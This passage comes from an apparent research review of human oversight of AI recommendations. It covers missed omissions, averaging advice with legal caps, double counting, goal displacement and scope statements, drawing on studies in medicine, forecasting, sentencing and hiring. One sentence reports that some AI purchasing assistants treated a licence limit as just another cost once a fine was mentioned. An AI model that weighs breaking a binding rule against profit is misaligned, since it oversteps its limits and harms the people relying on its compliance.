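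Language models can also act on a plan once a person approves it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used such an agent for six everyday tasks, including flight bookings, credit card payments and travel itineraries. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Involving users in both stages helped them repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes in execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the outcome. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting wrong results. Involvement also took considerable mental effort, and it made the plan worse for some tasks.

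A plan with no step for one of the user's requirements can look as orderly as a plan that meets them all, so this kind of misplaced trust could well lead people to miss an unlisted rule. However, He and colleagues measured trust and performance in general and did not single out missing requirements. They compared degrees of user involvement with the agent, so their study does not show how well people would have met the same requirements by themselves.

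### Whether people miss omissions more often than stated errors

Direct comparisons give surprisingly little support to the idea that a missing fact is harder to catch than a wrong one, although *For the record*, a review of voice software that drafts clinical notes, makes this point about simulation studies.

The physicians in the study of patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. Fox and colleagues cautiously conclude that human reviewers miss omissions, but not more often than other errors. Language models do miss omissions more often. Across eight ways of using a model to grade clinical notes, the model scored a note with added or altered content below its correct version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, the range fell to 50% to 63%, and guessing would score 50%.

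There is very little evidence for the human half of this contrast. Twenty physicians each saw two errors of each kind, which gave them 40 chances to catch an omission and 40 to catch a factual error. A study this small could easily miss a true gap of 20 percentage points. The errors also differed in more than their type. A misspelt medicine name is easy to overlook for reasons unrelated to omissions, and the ketoacidosis draft pointed to the wrong illness as well as leaving out the warning. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, ran no human comparison of their own.

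Other figures for human reviewers cover only one kind of error. In one study of omission flags, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues treat this figure as an optimistic upper bound. Two physicians who judged whether medical texts contained a stated error were right 81% and 69% of the time. These scores also count correct judgements about error-free texts, so they can't be compared with the 50.4%.

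The prescribing experiment allows a better comparison because it also measured both kinds of error without an aid. When the aid failed, students missed the unsafe medicine in 77.8% of cases and followed the false alarm in 64.3%. Omission errors therefore appeared more common, but the difference was statistically clear only in the interrupted cases. These rates also don't account for how hard each task was to begin with, since students without an aid missed about half of the unsafe medicines but rarely withheld a safe one.

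One way to allow for this is to count only the cases that students would have got right by themselves. Without an aid, they caught 50.9% of the unsafe medicines, and the failing aid lowered that by 28.7 points, or about 56%. They correctly prescribed the safe medicine 92.6% of the time without an aid, and the false alarm lowered that by 56.9 points, or about 61%. Measured this way, the missing warning and the false warning reduced accuracy by similar proportions. The two errors always occurred together, so neither figure isolates the effect of one error, but the result agrees with the study of patient messages. The high rate of missed unsafe medicines seems to have come more from hard cases combined with a misleading aid than from any particular tendency to overlook what the aid left out.

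## Rules remembered but wrongly combined with the recommendation

A manager who reads the cap in the licence can still place an unlawful order, because she may compromise between the tool's recommendation of 100 and the licence's limit of 60. People who receive a number as advice usually settle somewhere between it and their own number. This works well for estimates, but here any order between the two figures would exceed the cap.

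### Splitting the difference with a limit

Researchers describe this habit with a simple formula. If a is the advice, h is the reviewer's own figure and w is the weight she gives the advice, her decision is

d = w·a + (1 − w)·h.

The weight w runs from 0, where the manager ignores the advice, to 1, where she adopts it. If the tool recommends 100 units (a), her own figure is the licence cap of 60 (h), and w is 0.5, she orders 80 units, which is 20 more than the licence allows. Her order exceeds the cap by w × (100 − 60), so trusting the tool less makes the breach smaller, but any positive w still causes one.

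People generally give advice less than half the weight in their final estimate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues that put the average weight at 0.39. A manager who gave the tool that weight would order about 76 units. To average and still stay within the cap, she would have to start from a figure far below the cap.

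| Weight on the tool's 100 | Order if her own figure is 60 | Highest own figure that keeps the order lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68 | 50 |
| 0.39 | About 76 | About 34 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |

The habit is usually a good one. When two people are equally accurate, the average of their estimates tends to be closer to the truth because their errors partly cancel, especially if those errors are independent. If the tool put demand at 100 and the manager at 60, 80 would be a sensible forecast. But the 60 in the licence is a rule, not an estimate, so it contains no error for the tool's figure to cancel.

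Assuming that profit falls steadily as the order moves away from the tool's recommendation, the right response is to order the smaller of the recommended amount and the cap. If the shelves are empty, that means ordering 60 units when the tool recommends 100, and 50 when it recommends 50. Averaging the recommendation with the cap gives the wrong order in both cases. When the tool recommends 100, the manager orders 80, which exceeds the cap. When it recommends 50, she orders 55, which is lawful but departs from the recommendation for no reason, because the licence only limits how many units she may keep.

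People may be tempted to make the same kind of compromise when a rule is not a number. Suppose a system recommends the full dose of a drug that a doctor knows the patient must not take. Prescribing half the dose would be like ordering 80 units, and it would still break the rule.

The average weight is a poor guide to how many managers would break a cap. If every manager gave the tool's figure a weight of 0.39, all of them would break the cap. But the average would also be 0.39 if 39 managers in 100 adopted the tool's figure and the other 61 kept their own, and then only those 39 would break it.

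There is some evidence that people divide in this way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge whether invented patients had a urinary tract infection. Some saw a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool, and others saw the result of a familiar dipstick urine test with the same stated accuracy. On average, the AI prediction moved physicians' estimates 41% less than the dipstick did. Much of that gap arose because 34.1% of physicians in the AI group hardly changed their estimates for most patients, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. Among physicians who did use the result, a positive AI prediction carried about as much weight as a positive dipstick.

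The manager might also order 80 because she has come to care more about sales than about the licence, in which case correcting her arithmetic would not help.

### Forecasting with private information

The best evidence that people average when they should not comes from forecasting. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants sometimes knew things that an algorithm did not. The hypothesis was that participants would use *naïve advice weighting*, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had valuable information of their own.

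In the first experiment, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They behaved largely as expected, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

People who always give an algorithm's forecast the same weight deviate from it too little in some cases and too much in others. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. For the first, the forecaster knows about a large order that isn't in the algorithm's data, and she correctly predicts 160. If she weights the two forecasts equally, she gets 130, which is too close to the algorithm's. For the second, she knows nothing extra, and her prediction of 120 is a worse guess than the algorithm's. Equal weights give 110, when she should have left the forecast at 100. No single weight is right for both products, because trusting the algorithm more would improve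 the second forecast but make the first one worse.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains the problem mathematically. A forecaster's figure combines information that others also have with information that only she has. Averaging can't separate the two, so it gives the shared information full weight but dilutes the private information. In the example, the algorithm and the forecaster agree on the first 100 units, so the average includes all 100, but it includes only half of the large order.

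In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which kinds of data, or features, the algorithm used in its predictions. This reduced prediction error by 25%. Listing the features can help even when nobody explains how the algorithm works. A forecaster who can see that the algorithm has no data on new orders knows that its forecast doesn't account for the large order.

The third experiment tried to stop people from averaging. It encouraged them to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for information that they alone had. This reduced prediction error by 34%. The formula they were to use was d = a + p, where p is the adjustment for private information. In the example, p is 60 for the first product and 0 for the second, so both forecasts are correct.

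*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, had proposed a similar change. Instead of asking people for a complete forecast, it suggested asking how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information it does not use. Using simplified mathematical models, the paper proved that this makes predictions more accurate when human judgement contains random error. A complete forecast also includes a person's mistakes about matters the algorithm already handles well.

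Applying these results to binding rules is an inference, because the participants were predicting demand and had no limit to obey. Moving a forecast halfway towards the truth improves it, but an order reduced only halfway towards a legal cap is still unlawful. A manager who would average two forecasts might also see at once that she cannot average a forecast with a limit set by a licence. The experiments measured the size of errors, so they cannot show how many people would have stopped at a limit.

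### Counting the same rule twice

Adjusting a recommendation for private information works only if the tool doesn't already have that information. Suppose the tool usually recommends about 80 units, and the manager habitually subtracts 20 because of the cap. Someone then enters the licence into the tool, which now recommends 60 without showing the reason. She subtracts her usual 20 and orders 40. The order is lawful, but the shop may run out of solvent.

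She would have avoided this by comparing the order with the cap. Both are 60, so the order stays at 60 however many times she checks. Double counting happens when she treats the cap as a reason to subtract something. Rules that do require such a change are riskier. If a patient's kidney disease means that a doctor must halve a dose, and the system has already halved it, a doctor who halves it again will prescribe a quarter of the normal amount.

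Radiologists appear to make a related mistake with evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw either the image alone or the image with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists because most of the medical conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

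In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both drew on the same X-ray. A faint shadow that worries a radiologist may also have raised the AI's estimate, so she counts the shadow twice if she treats that estimate as new evidence.

Neglecting the overlap is the more damaging of these errors. The researchers' theoretical analysis showed that people who only gave the AI too little weight would still benefit from seeing its predictions, but that the predictions could make some diagnoses worse if people ignored the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also models people who combine AI advice imperfectly with their own information. In that model, the value of the advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person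 already knows.

Agarwal and colleagues had to infer the double counting from a statistical model, because they could not control how much information the radiologists and the AI shared. Huang and colleagues were able to vary this overlap in the second part of their experiment. The Danish physicians judged three more patients and saw both an AI prediction and a dipstick result for each. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account and others that it had not. The first group also saw a reminder directly beneath the dipstick result on every decision screen.

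This difference should have changed the physicians' estimates of infection. For one set of physicians, the AI correctly identified 90% of infected patients and 70% of uninfected ones, while the dipstick identified 80% and 60%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, a positive AI prediction multiplies the odds of infection by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a positive dipstick multiplies them by 0.8/0.4 = 2. A physician who started at 50% should therefore estimate about 86% after two independent positive results, but only 75% if the AI had already made full use of the dipstick.

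Physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount in both groups. If they had followed Bayes' rule, the average change would have been 7.3 percentage points smaller in the overlap group, but the data rule out a difference of more than about 3 points in that direction. Relative to Bayes' rule, physicians overreacted to two positive results when the results overlapped and underreacted when they were independent. People in the forecasting experiments also failed to adjust their responses when the situation called for it.

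Some physicians may have ignored the AI in both groups, which would also make the groups look alike without double counting. But even if a third of them ignored it, as in the first part of the experiment, the expected difference would still be nearly 5 points. This rough calculation suggests that ignoring the AI cannot explain the whole result.

The double counting also affected treatment, as physicians were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a positive AI prediction and a positive dipstick than after an equally informative AI prediction alone. The patients and the AI tool were hypothetical, and the study is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. Still, the participants were practising doctors and the reminder was prominent. Telling reviewers that a tool has already applied a rule may therefore not stop them from applying it again, at least when doing so is a matter of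 judgement.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies where planners adjusted software forecasts by hand. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. One plausible explanation is that planners made large changes when they knew about something specific, such as a promotion, and small ones in response to patterns the software had already picked up. But random tinkering would produce much the same result, so these data do not establish that the planners were counting those patterns twice.

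### Applying a rule that does not apply

A reviewer can also remember a real rule and apply it to the wrong case. The manager might apply the solvent cap to a water-based cleaner, or keep to 60 units after the authority has raised her limit.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest evidence is the prescribing experiment described earlier, in which students without an aid rarely withheld a safe medicine but missed about half of the unsafe ones. If reviewers of AI recommendations behave similarly, they will overlook rules far more often than they invent them. The comparison is loose, because a student could leave out a safe medicine for reasons unrelated to a misapplied rule.

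These mistakes are probably also harder to discover afterwards. An inspector may notice 100 units in a storeroom licensed for 60, but nobody is likely to investigate an order that was smaller than necessary.

### Reviewers who supply what the tool lacks

People sometimes do better at combining what they know with a recommendation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A tool gave each case a risk score, and the screeners decided whether to open an investigation. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to display a score that misestimated the risk. The screeners were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

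This is encouraging because the screeners were doing their normal jobs and the errors were real. They also had information that the tool did not use, including what the caller had told them. But the study examined wrong scores rather than omitted rules, and it does not show which information led screeners to override a score. Although they were less likely to follow wrong scores, some still did.

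The finding is also compatible with averaging. Someone who always gives a score half the weight will move further from it when it is far from her own assessment, as it often will be when the score is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, moving halfway may be enough to change the answer. The manager can stop at any number between 60 and 100, so moving halfway does not correct her order.

The radiology experiment also found that people can use information an AI lacks well. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses on average, while the AI's predictions did not.

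People may rely too heavily on what they know. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked online participants to judge whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an AI's estimate to help them. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but still made too little use of them, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. The radiology study instead attributes the problem to too little weight on the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise reports that people put weight on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

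This kind of overconfidence could protect a manager who correctly remembers her licence's cap of 60, because she would be less willing to move away from it. A manager who remembers the cap as 80 would be just as reluctant to move, so overconfidence would not help her.

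## Rules outweighed by the goal the recommendation serves

A manager can remember the cap, know that she can't average it with the recommended amount, and still order more than 60 units. If the purchasing tool's report, which is about profit, shows her how many sales she will lose by ordering 60 units instead of 100, she may start to treat the licence as one more cost, as some of the AI purchasing assistants did when their prompt mentioned a fine. In this error, called *goal displacement*, the reviewer knows the rule and could apply it, but gives it less weight because the recommendation makes another goal so prominent.

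### Telling the three errors apart

The final order rarely shows which error the manager made. If she orders 100 units, she may have forgotten the licence or decided that the sales were worth the risk. If she orders 80, she may have averaged the two figures or chosen to take a smaller risk. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing one part of the review at a time.

| Change to the review | She forgot the cap and ordered 100 | She averaged and ordered 80 | She let profit outweigh the cap |
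|---|---|---|---|
| Remind her of the cap just before she approves | Order falls to 60 | Order stays at 80 | Little change |
| Raise the tool's figure to 120, with no extra profit | Order rises to 120 | Order rises to 90 | Little change |
| Show a larger loss of profit from ordering only 60 | No change | No change | Breaches become larger or more common |

In practice, the first test would give a less clear result, because a reminder can also make the licence seem more important. Asking managers whether they remember the cap has the same drawback, since the question reminds them of it. The experimenter could instead ask a separate group who review the same orders. No published experiment appears to have run all three tests on a binding rule, but one study of risk scores used separate groups in this way.

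### Risk scores in an experiment

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked whether a risk score changes only people's estimates of risk, or also how much weight they give it. They recruited 2,140 people online in the United States. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, whom a court can release or hold in jail. Release protects a defendant's liberty, but the defendant may miss the trial or be arrested again. The others considered applications for government home improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes but carry a risk of default. A tutorial explained these competing aims to everyone.

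Some participants saw a score estimating each person's risk, without any advice on what to decide. A quarter of the participants predicted the risk themselves, and the rest made the decisions. Green and Chen used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant to estimate the risk that the decision-makers perceived. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same perceived risk.

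If r is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, their results for defendants were

log-odds of detention without the score = −2.74 + 0.60r

log-odds of detention with the score = −3.88 + 0.87r.

The second line is steeper, so perceived risk had more influence on participants who saw the score. The lines cross at a risk of about 42%. The score lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by about 9 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. In simulations, the greater weight on perceived risk widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

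The change was larger for loans. The score lowered participants' average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. If the score had changed only those predictions, the simulated rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. Instead it was 23.2%, because participants who saw the score were more reluctant to accept any given level of risk.

Participants who had seen the score did not seem to notice that they gave risk more weight in their decisions. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than participants who had not seen it. A manager may likewise sincerely report that she put the licence first when she gave most weight to sales, so interviews alone are a poor test for goal displacement.

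The method assumes that the decision-makers perceived the same risk as the people who made predictions. But only the predictors earned a bonus for accuracy, so they may have paid more attention to the score. If the decision-makers largely ignored it, loan rejections would have stayed about the same, as they did. This may explain part of the result but not all of it, because rejection rates tended to be higher for applicants who were seen as riskier. Also, liberty and help for poorer applicants are aims that a decision-maker may weigh against risk. The experiment shows how people can come to give such aims less weight, but we can only infer that they would do the same with a fixed legal limit.

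### Judges who kept a consideration that the score reversed

Judges in Virginia gave a risk score less influence over one group of defendants than its designers intended. The state's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision.

A defendant's youth can be difficult to weigh. *Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer, 2018) gives the example of a 19-year-old whose friends draw her into stealing a car. A judge may be lenient because she is young and easily influenced, but her age also raises her risk score because young people reoffend more often.

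*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced sentences. Defendants who scored just low enough for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it. But judges continued to show leniency to young defendants with high scores. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, both relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

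This discretion protected young people from a harsher policy, but judges also locked up more than half of the people recommended for the lenient option, whom the score had rated as low risk. In the published study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. According to a policy brief by Walter (2023), their later simulations showed that following the recommendations would have lowered incarceration considerably without making the public less safe.

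Part of the apparent conflict between the Virginia results and the online experiment comes from the choice of comparison. The judges sentenced young defendants more harshly with the score than without it. They look resistant when compared with the simulation, which shows how much harsher they could have become. Stevenson and Doleac also observed only the judges' decisions, so they can't tell whether the 4-point rise occurred because judges changed their estimates of risk or gave risk more weight.

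The judges were also familiar with leniency towards the young, a long-standing practice in sentencing, and every case file gives the defendant's age, which could remind them of it. The online participants had read about liberty in a tutorial a few minutes earlier, and nothing in a defendant's profile would have reminded them of it. If this explains the difference, a manager who has ordered solvent under the same cap for ten years should be harder to sway than one who first read the licence this morning, but nobody appears to have tested that.

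In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. A report that predicts an exceptional profit might therefore be more likely to outweigh a rule than one that predicts an ordinary profit.

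### Recommendations that favour one group

Employers in the United States and the European Union may not reject people because of their race or sex. A ranked list of applicants seldom includes this rule, but whoever chooses from the list must still follow it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what people do when such a list is biased. They had 528 people in the United States choose applicants to interview for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people. Four of the applicants were qualified, and raters had judged their work histories similar in quality. Two of these four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any selection that included him. Each remaining selection therefore had two people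 from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

Without AI advice, white applicants got two of the three places about 49% of the time for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status ones. For high-status jobs, the rate rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. The widely quoted figure that people followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time comes from these results, which are for the most extreme bias and high-status jobs. With milder bias, modelled on what the researchers had measured in real language models, participants favoured each group at about the same rate as the AI did.

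The experiment shows a strong influence, but goal displacement may not explain it. The applicants were similar and the task forced an uneven choice, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. Participants did not have to give up a better applicant or sacrifice any other goal. The researchers had also told them only that the study was about whether the AI's choices resembled people's and saved time, so many participants may not have been thinking about discrimination.

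A reminder might have helped. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who went against the stereotype for the job, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. If the effect is real, inattention explains some of the bias.

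Distrust of the AI gave participants only partial protection. Those who said its recommendations were unimportant still changed their choices by about 4 points on average when the AI followed the usual stereotypes, and by about 49 points when it reversed them. They may have recognised and resisted a familiar kind of discrimination but missed an unfamiliar one. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation.

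### Discriminatory advice and the employer's interests

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closer to goal displacement, because its reviewers received a warning and had money at stake. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Those hiring earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and those lending kept whatever the borrower repaid.

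One group had no AI. Another used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, so forgetting is a weak explanation for what they did. They also couldn't settle on a middle figure, because they had to choose between two people.

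The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. The advice had only a modest influence, however. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that overseers followed the AI in 55% of cases, and someone choosing at random between two applicants would agree with it about half the time. The 90% in the American experiment is not comparable, because those participants had little other information to base their choice on, while these applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score.

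Some of the discrimination came from the professionals themselves. Before making any choices, 51% said they preferred male applicants and 60% preferred Germans, with Germans and Italians each favouring their own nationality. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. People's choices reflected their own preferences about as much with an AI as without one, which is evidence against the AI having replaced their goals with its own criteria.

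The employer's interests may have mattered more to participants than fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment contained such a conflict. In the researchers' own checks, the generic hiring model classified 91% of applicants correctly and the fair one 85%, so a professional who wanted to earn more had some reason to accept the discriminatory advice. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate data to test the models on.

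Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this attitude is. Since everyone's pay depended on the chosen applicants' performance, the experiment also can't show how much the money mattered. Paying half of the professionals a flat fee would have tested that. If they had followed the generic AI less often than the others, the profit motive would be a better explanation than trust in the software.

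### Breaking a rule or using discretion

Reviewers in these studies gave some norms less weight than they might have, but did not necessarily break a rule. The solvent cap is a rule in the sense legal writers use, because it defines exactly what someone must do, whereas a standard leaves room for judgement.

Pretrial release is closer to a standard than to a rule. A judge has to balance risk against liberty, and the law does not fix the weights. A judge who becomes somewhat more cautious after seeing a score has probably broken no rule. Green and Chen object that if many judges do the same, policy has changed without anyone debating it. In Virginia, judges could lawfully follow the recommendation or depart from it, so their leniency was an exercise of discretion. A judge who stopped considering a defendant's circumstances might still fail in a duty, even if the sentence was within the permitted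 range.

The ban on discrimination is harder to classify because it is binding but restricts only the reasons for a choice. An employer may lawfully interview two white applicants and one Black applicant of similar quality, but not if race decided the selection. A reviewer who accepts a biased ranking may not know that race decided it. The manager can check her order against the cap before she signs, but a recruiter can't fully check a single shortlist against the ban, because bias may become clear only across many decisions.

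### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Many laws and policies rely on a human reviewer to catch such problems. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Green, who also co-wrote the risk score experiment, finds two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight these policies call for. Second, if that oversight doesn't work, the policy makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and the front-line worker who approved the algorithm's mistakes gets the blame for them.

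Green would still allow agencies to use algorithms with human review, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green argues that no amount of human review can make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision, so some algorithms would fail at the first step.

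Human oversight does sometimes succeed. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, and Virginia's judges kept to a principle that the score did not reflect. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts that people can catch errors, but describes an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, but does not include the public vote of approval that Green also requires.

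Others respond by asking more of the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions, rather than being "a merely procedural formality". *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, suggests that the anomalies Article 14 expects overseers to respond to may include unfair outputs. These definitions rule out rubber-stamping, but they don't resolve Green's first objection. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study had a warning, relevant experience and full power to override the AI, but discrimination still occurred.

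Wilson and colleagues would keep people in the process, because people are flexible and can be held accountable for decisions, but would test the person and the AI together. An organisation that does this can compare hundreds of selections and find a pattern of discrimination that even a very careful reviewer couldn't see in a single shortlist. The solvent cap doesn't require such a comparison. The shop could program the limit into the tool, which would make the manager's eagerness for sales matter much less.

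## Telling reviewers what the recommendation did not consider

If nobody programs the cap into the purchasing tool, the shop can at least add a notice to the report that the tool did not check the cap. Such a notice is called a *scope statement*, and it lists which facts or rules a recommendation did and did not take into account. The notice does not change the recommendation. Ordering 100 units would still be unlawful, so any benefit depends on what the manager does after reading the notice.

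### From the notice to a lawful order

The manager first has to learn from the notice that storage limits are missing. Then she has to recall or look up the cap of 60, and apply it as a limit by ordering 60 units instead of 80. If someone later enters the licence into the tool, she also has to avoid applying the cap a second time. If 90% of managers succeeded at each of the first three steps, only about 73% would place a lawful order after seeing the notice, and some of them would have remembered the cap without it.

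A general warning such as "This recommendation may be incomplete" helps little with any of these steps. It applies equally to every report, so it gives the manager no reason to treat this order differently, and she still has to work out what is missing. The people who saw pruned fault trees had a similar warning and still allowed far too little for the missing branches.

"Not checked: storage limits" is much more useful because it names the subject, which should remind the manager of the licence. It also corrects any assumption that the absence of a warning meant a passed check.

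The specific notice still does not include the cap itself, so if she misremembers it as 80, she may order 80 units and believe she has followed the rule. Printing the cap would prevent that, but the notice would then start to become a display of requirements.

To avoid double counting, reviewers need a different notice, such as "Already applied: storage limits", but a similar reminder did not stop the Danish physicians from counting the dipstick result twice.

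### Prompts about what a pricing model lacks

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested scope statements on 664 people in the United States who predicted house sale prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's predicted price. The researchers had withheld three of those facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. They chose the houses so that the missing facts would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, which meant participants could not do well just by always guessing higher than the model.

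Everyone practised on 12 houses, seeing the real price after each guess, and then priced 12 more without feedback. One group received no prompts. A second group read one message before practising that listed three facts the model lacked. The third group read the same message and then saw the three facts highlighted for every house, with a note that they might want to consider that the model lacked them.

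The repeated prompts changed how people arrived at their prices. When the researchers tried to reproduce participants' predictions using only the model's prediction and the three missing facts, the error fell by almost half in the group with repeated prompts. This drop came entirely from people with more experience of browsing homes for sale, who without the repeated prompts seemed to rely less on the model and more on their own judgment of the house. One experienced participant who had seen only the initial prompt dismissed the model's predictions, "especially since they were missing information". Less experienced people gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish when prompted repeatedly.

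But neither the initial prompt nor repeated prompts made people significantly more accurate than having no prompts. On average, participants came closer to the true price than the model did, by about $17,500 with no prompts, $15,600 with the initial prompt and $20,200 with repeated prompts. Among less experienced people, the initial prompt alone increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have reduced their trust in the model without showing them how to use it better. Repeated prompts appeared to prevent this.

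One likely reason for the null result is that people hardly needed the prompts. Across all three groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing facts when they described their method. They had only eight facts to read, and feedback during practice helped them learn which ones mattered. By contrast, showing people which data an algorithm used reduced their error in the forecasting experiments described earlier.

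A prompt that named the type of heating could have led participants to double count it by adjusting for something the model had largely covered. Heating type predicts price well by itself but adds less than one percentage point to the model's accuracy, because the other facts already carry most of the same information. The researchers saw no sign of double counting, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so participants could easily have learned to ignore it.

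The three missing facts were always on the screen, whereas the solvent manager has to remember her cap or look it up in a file. The experiment therefore tested whether people use a fact the model lacks, but not whether a notice helps them remember one.

### Statements about a language model's limits

People can read a clear scope statement and still give the recommendation too much weight. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided whether to hire invented candidates, with advice from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which had the most influence on the correct answer, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Participants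 decided on each candidate before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their decision.

Having the extra rating raised the accuracy of final decisions by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, 16.2 points among those who also saw a brief version of its reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw a long version. People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew what the AI lacked. Similarly, a few persuasive paragraphs about demand might weaken the effect of a notice that the AI did not consider storage limits. Every participant was told what the AI lacked, so the experiment cannot show how much telling them helped.

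*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) included a group without scope statements, although it studied explanations of an AI's scores, not recommendations. Its 316 participants received charts explaining why an AI had given applicants for a higher credit card limit their scores. One type of chart showed how much each fact had contributed to the score, and the other showed how the score would change if one fact changed. Neither type could answer every question about the score, so the right response to some test questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

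| What participants had while learning | Unanswerable questions recognised, contribution chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, change chart |
|---|---|---|
| The chart and a brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explained what the chart could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplied a chart with the answer | 65.7% | 60.6% |

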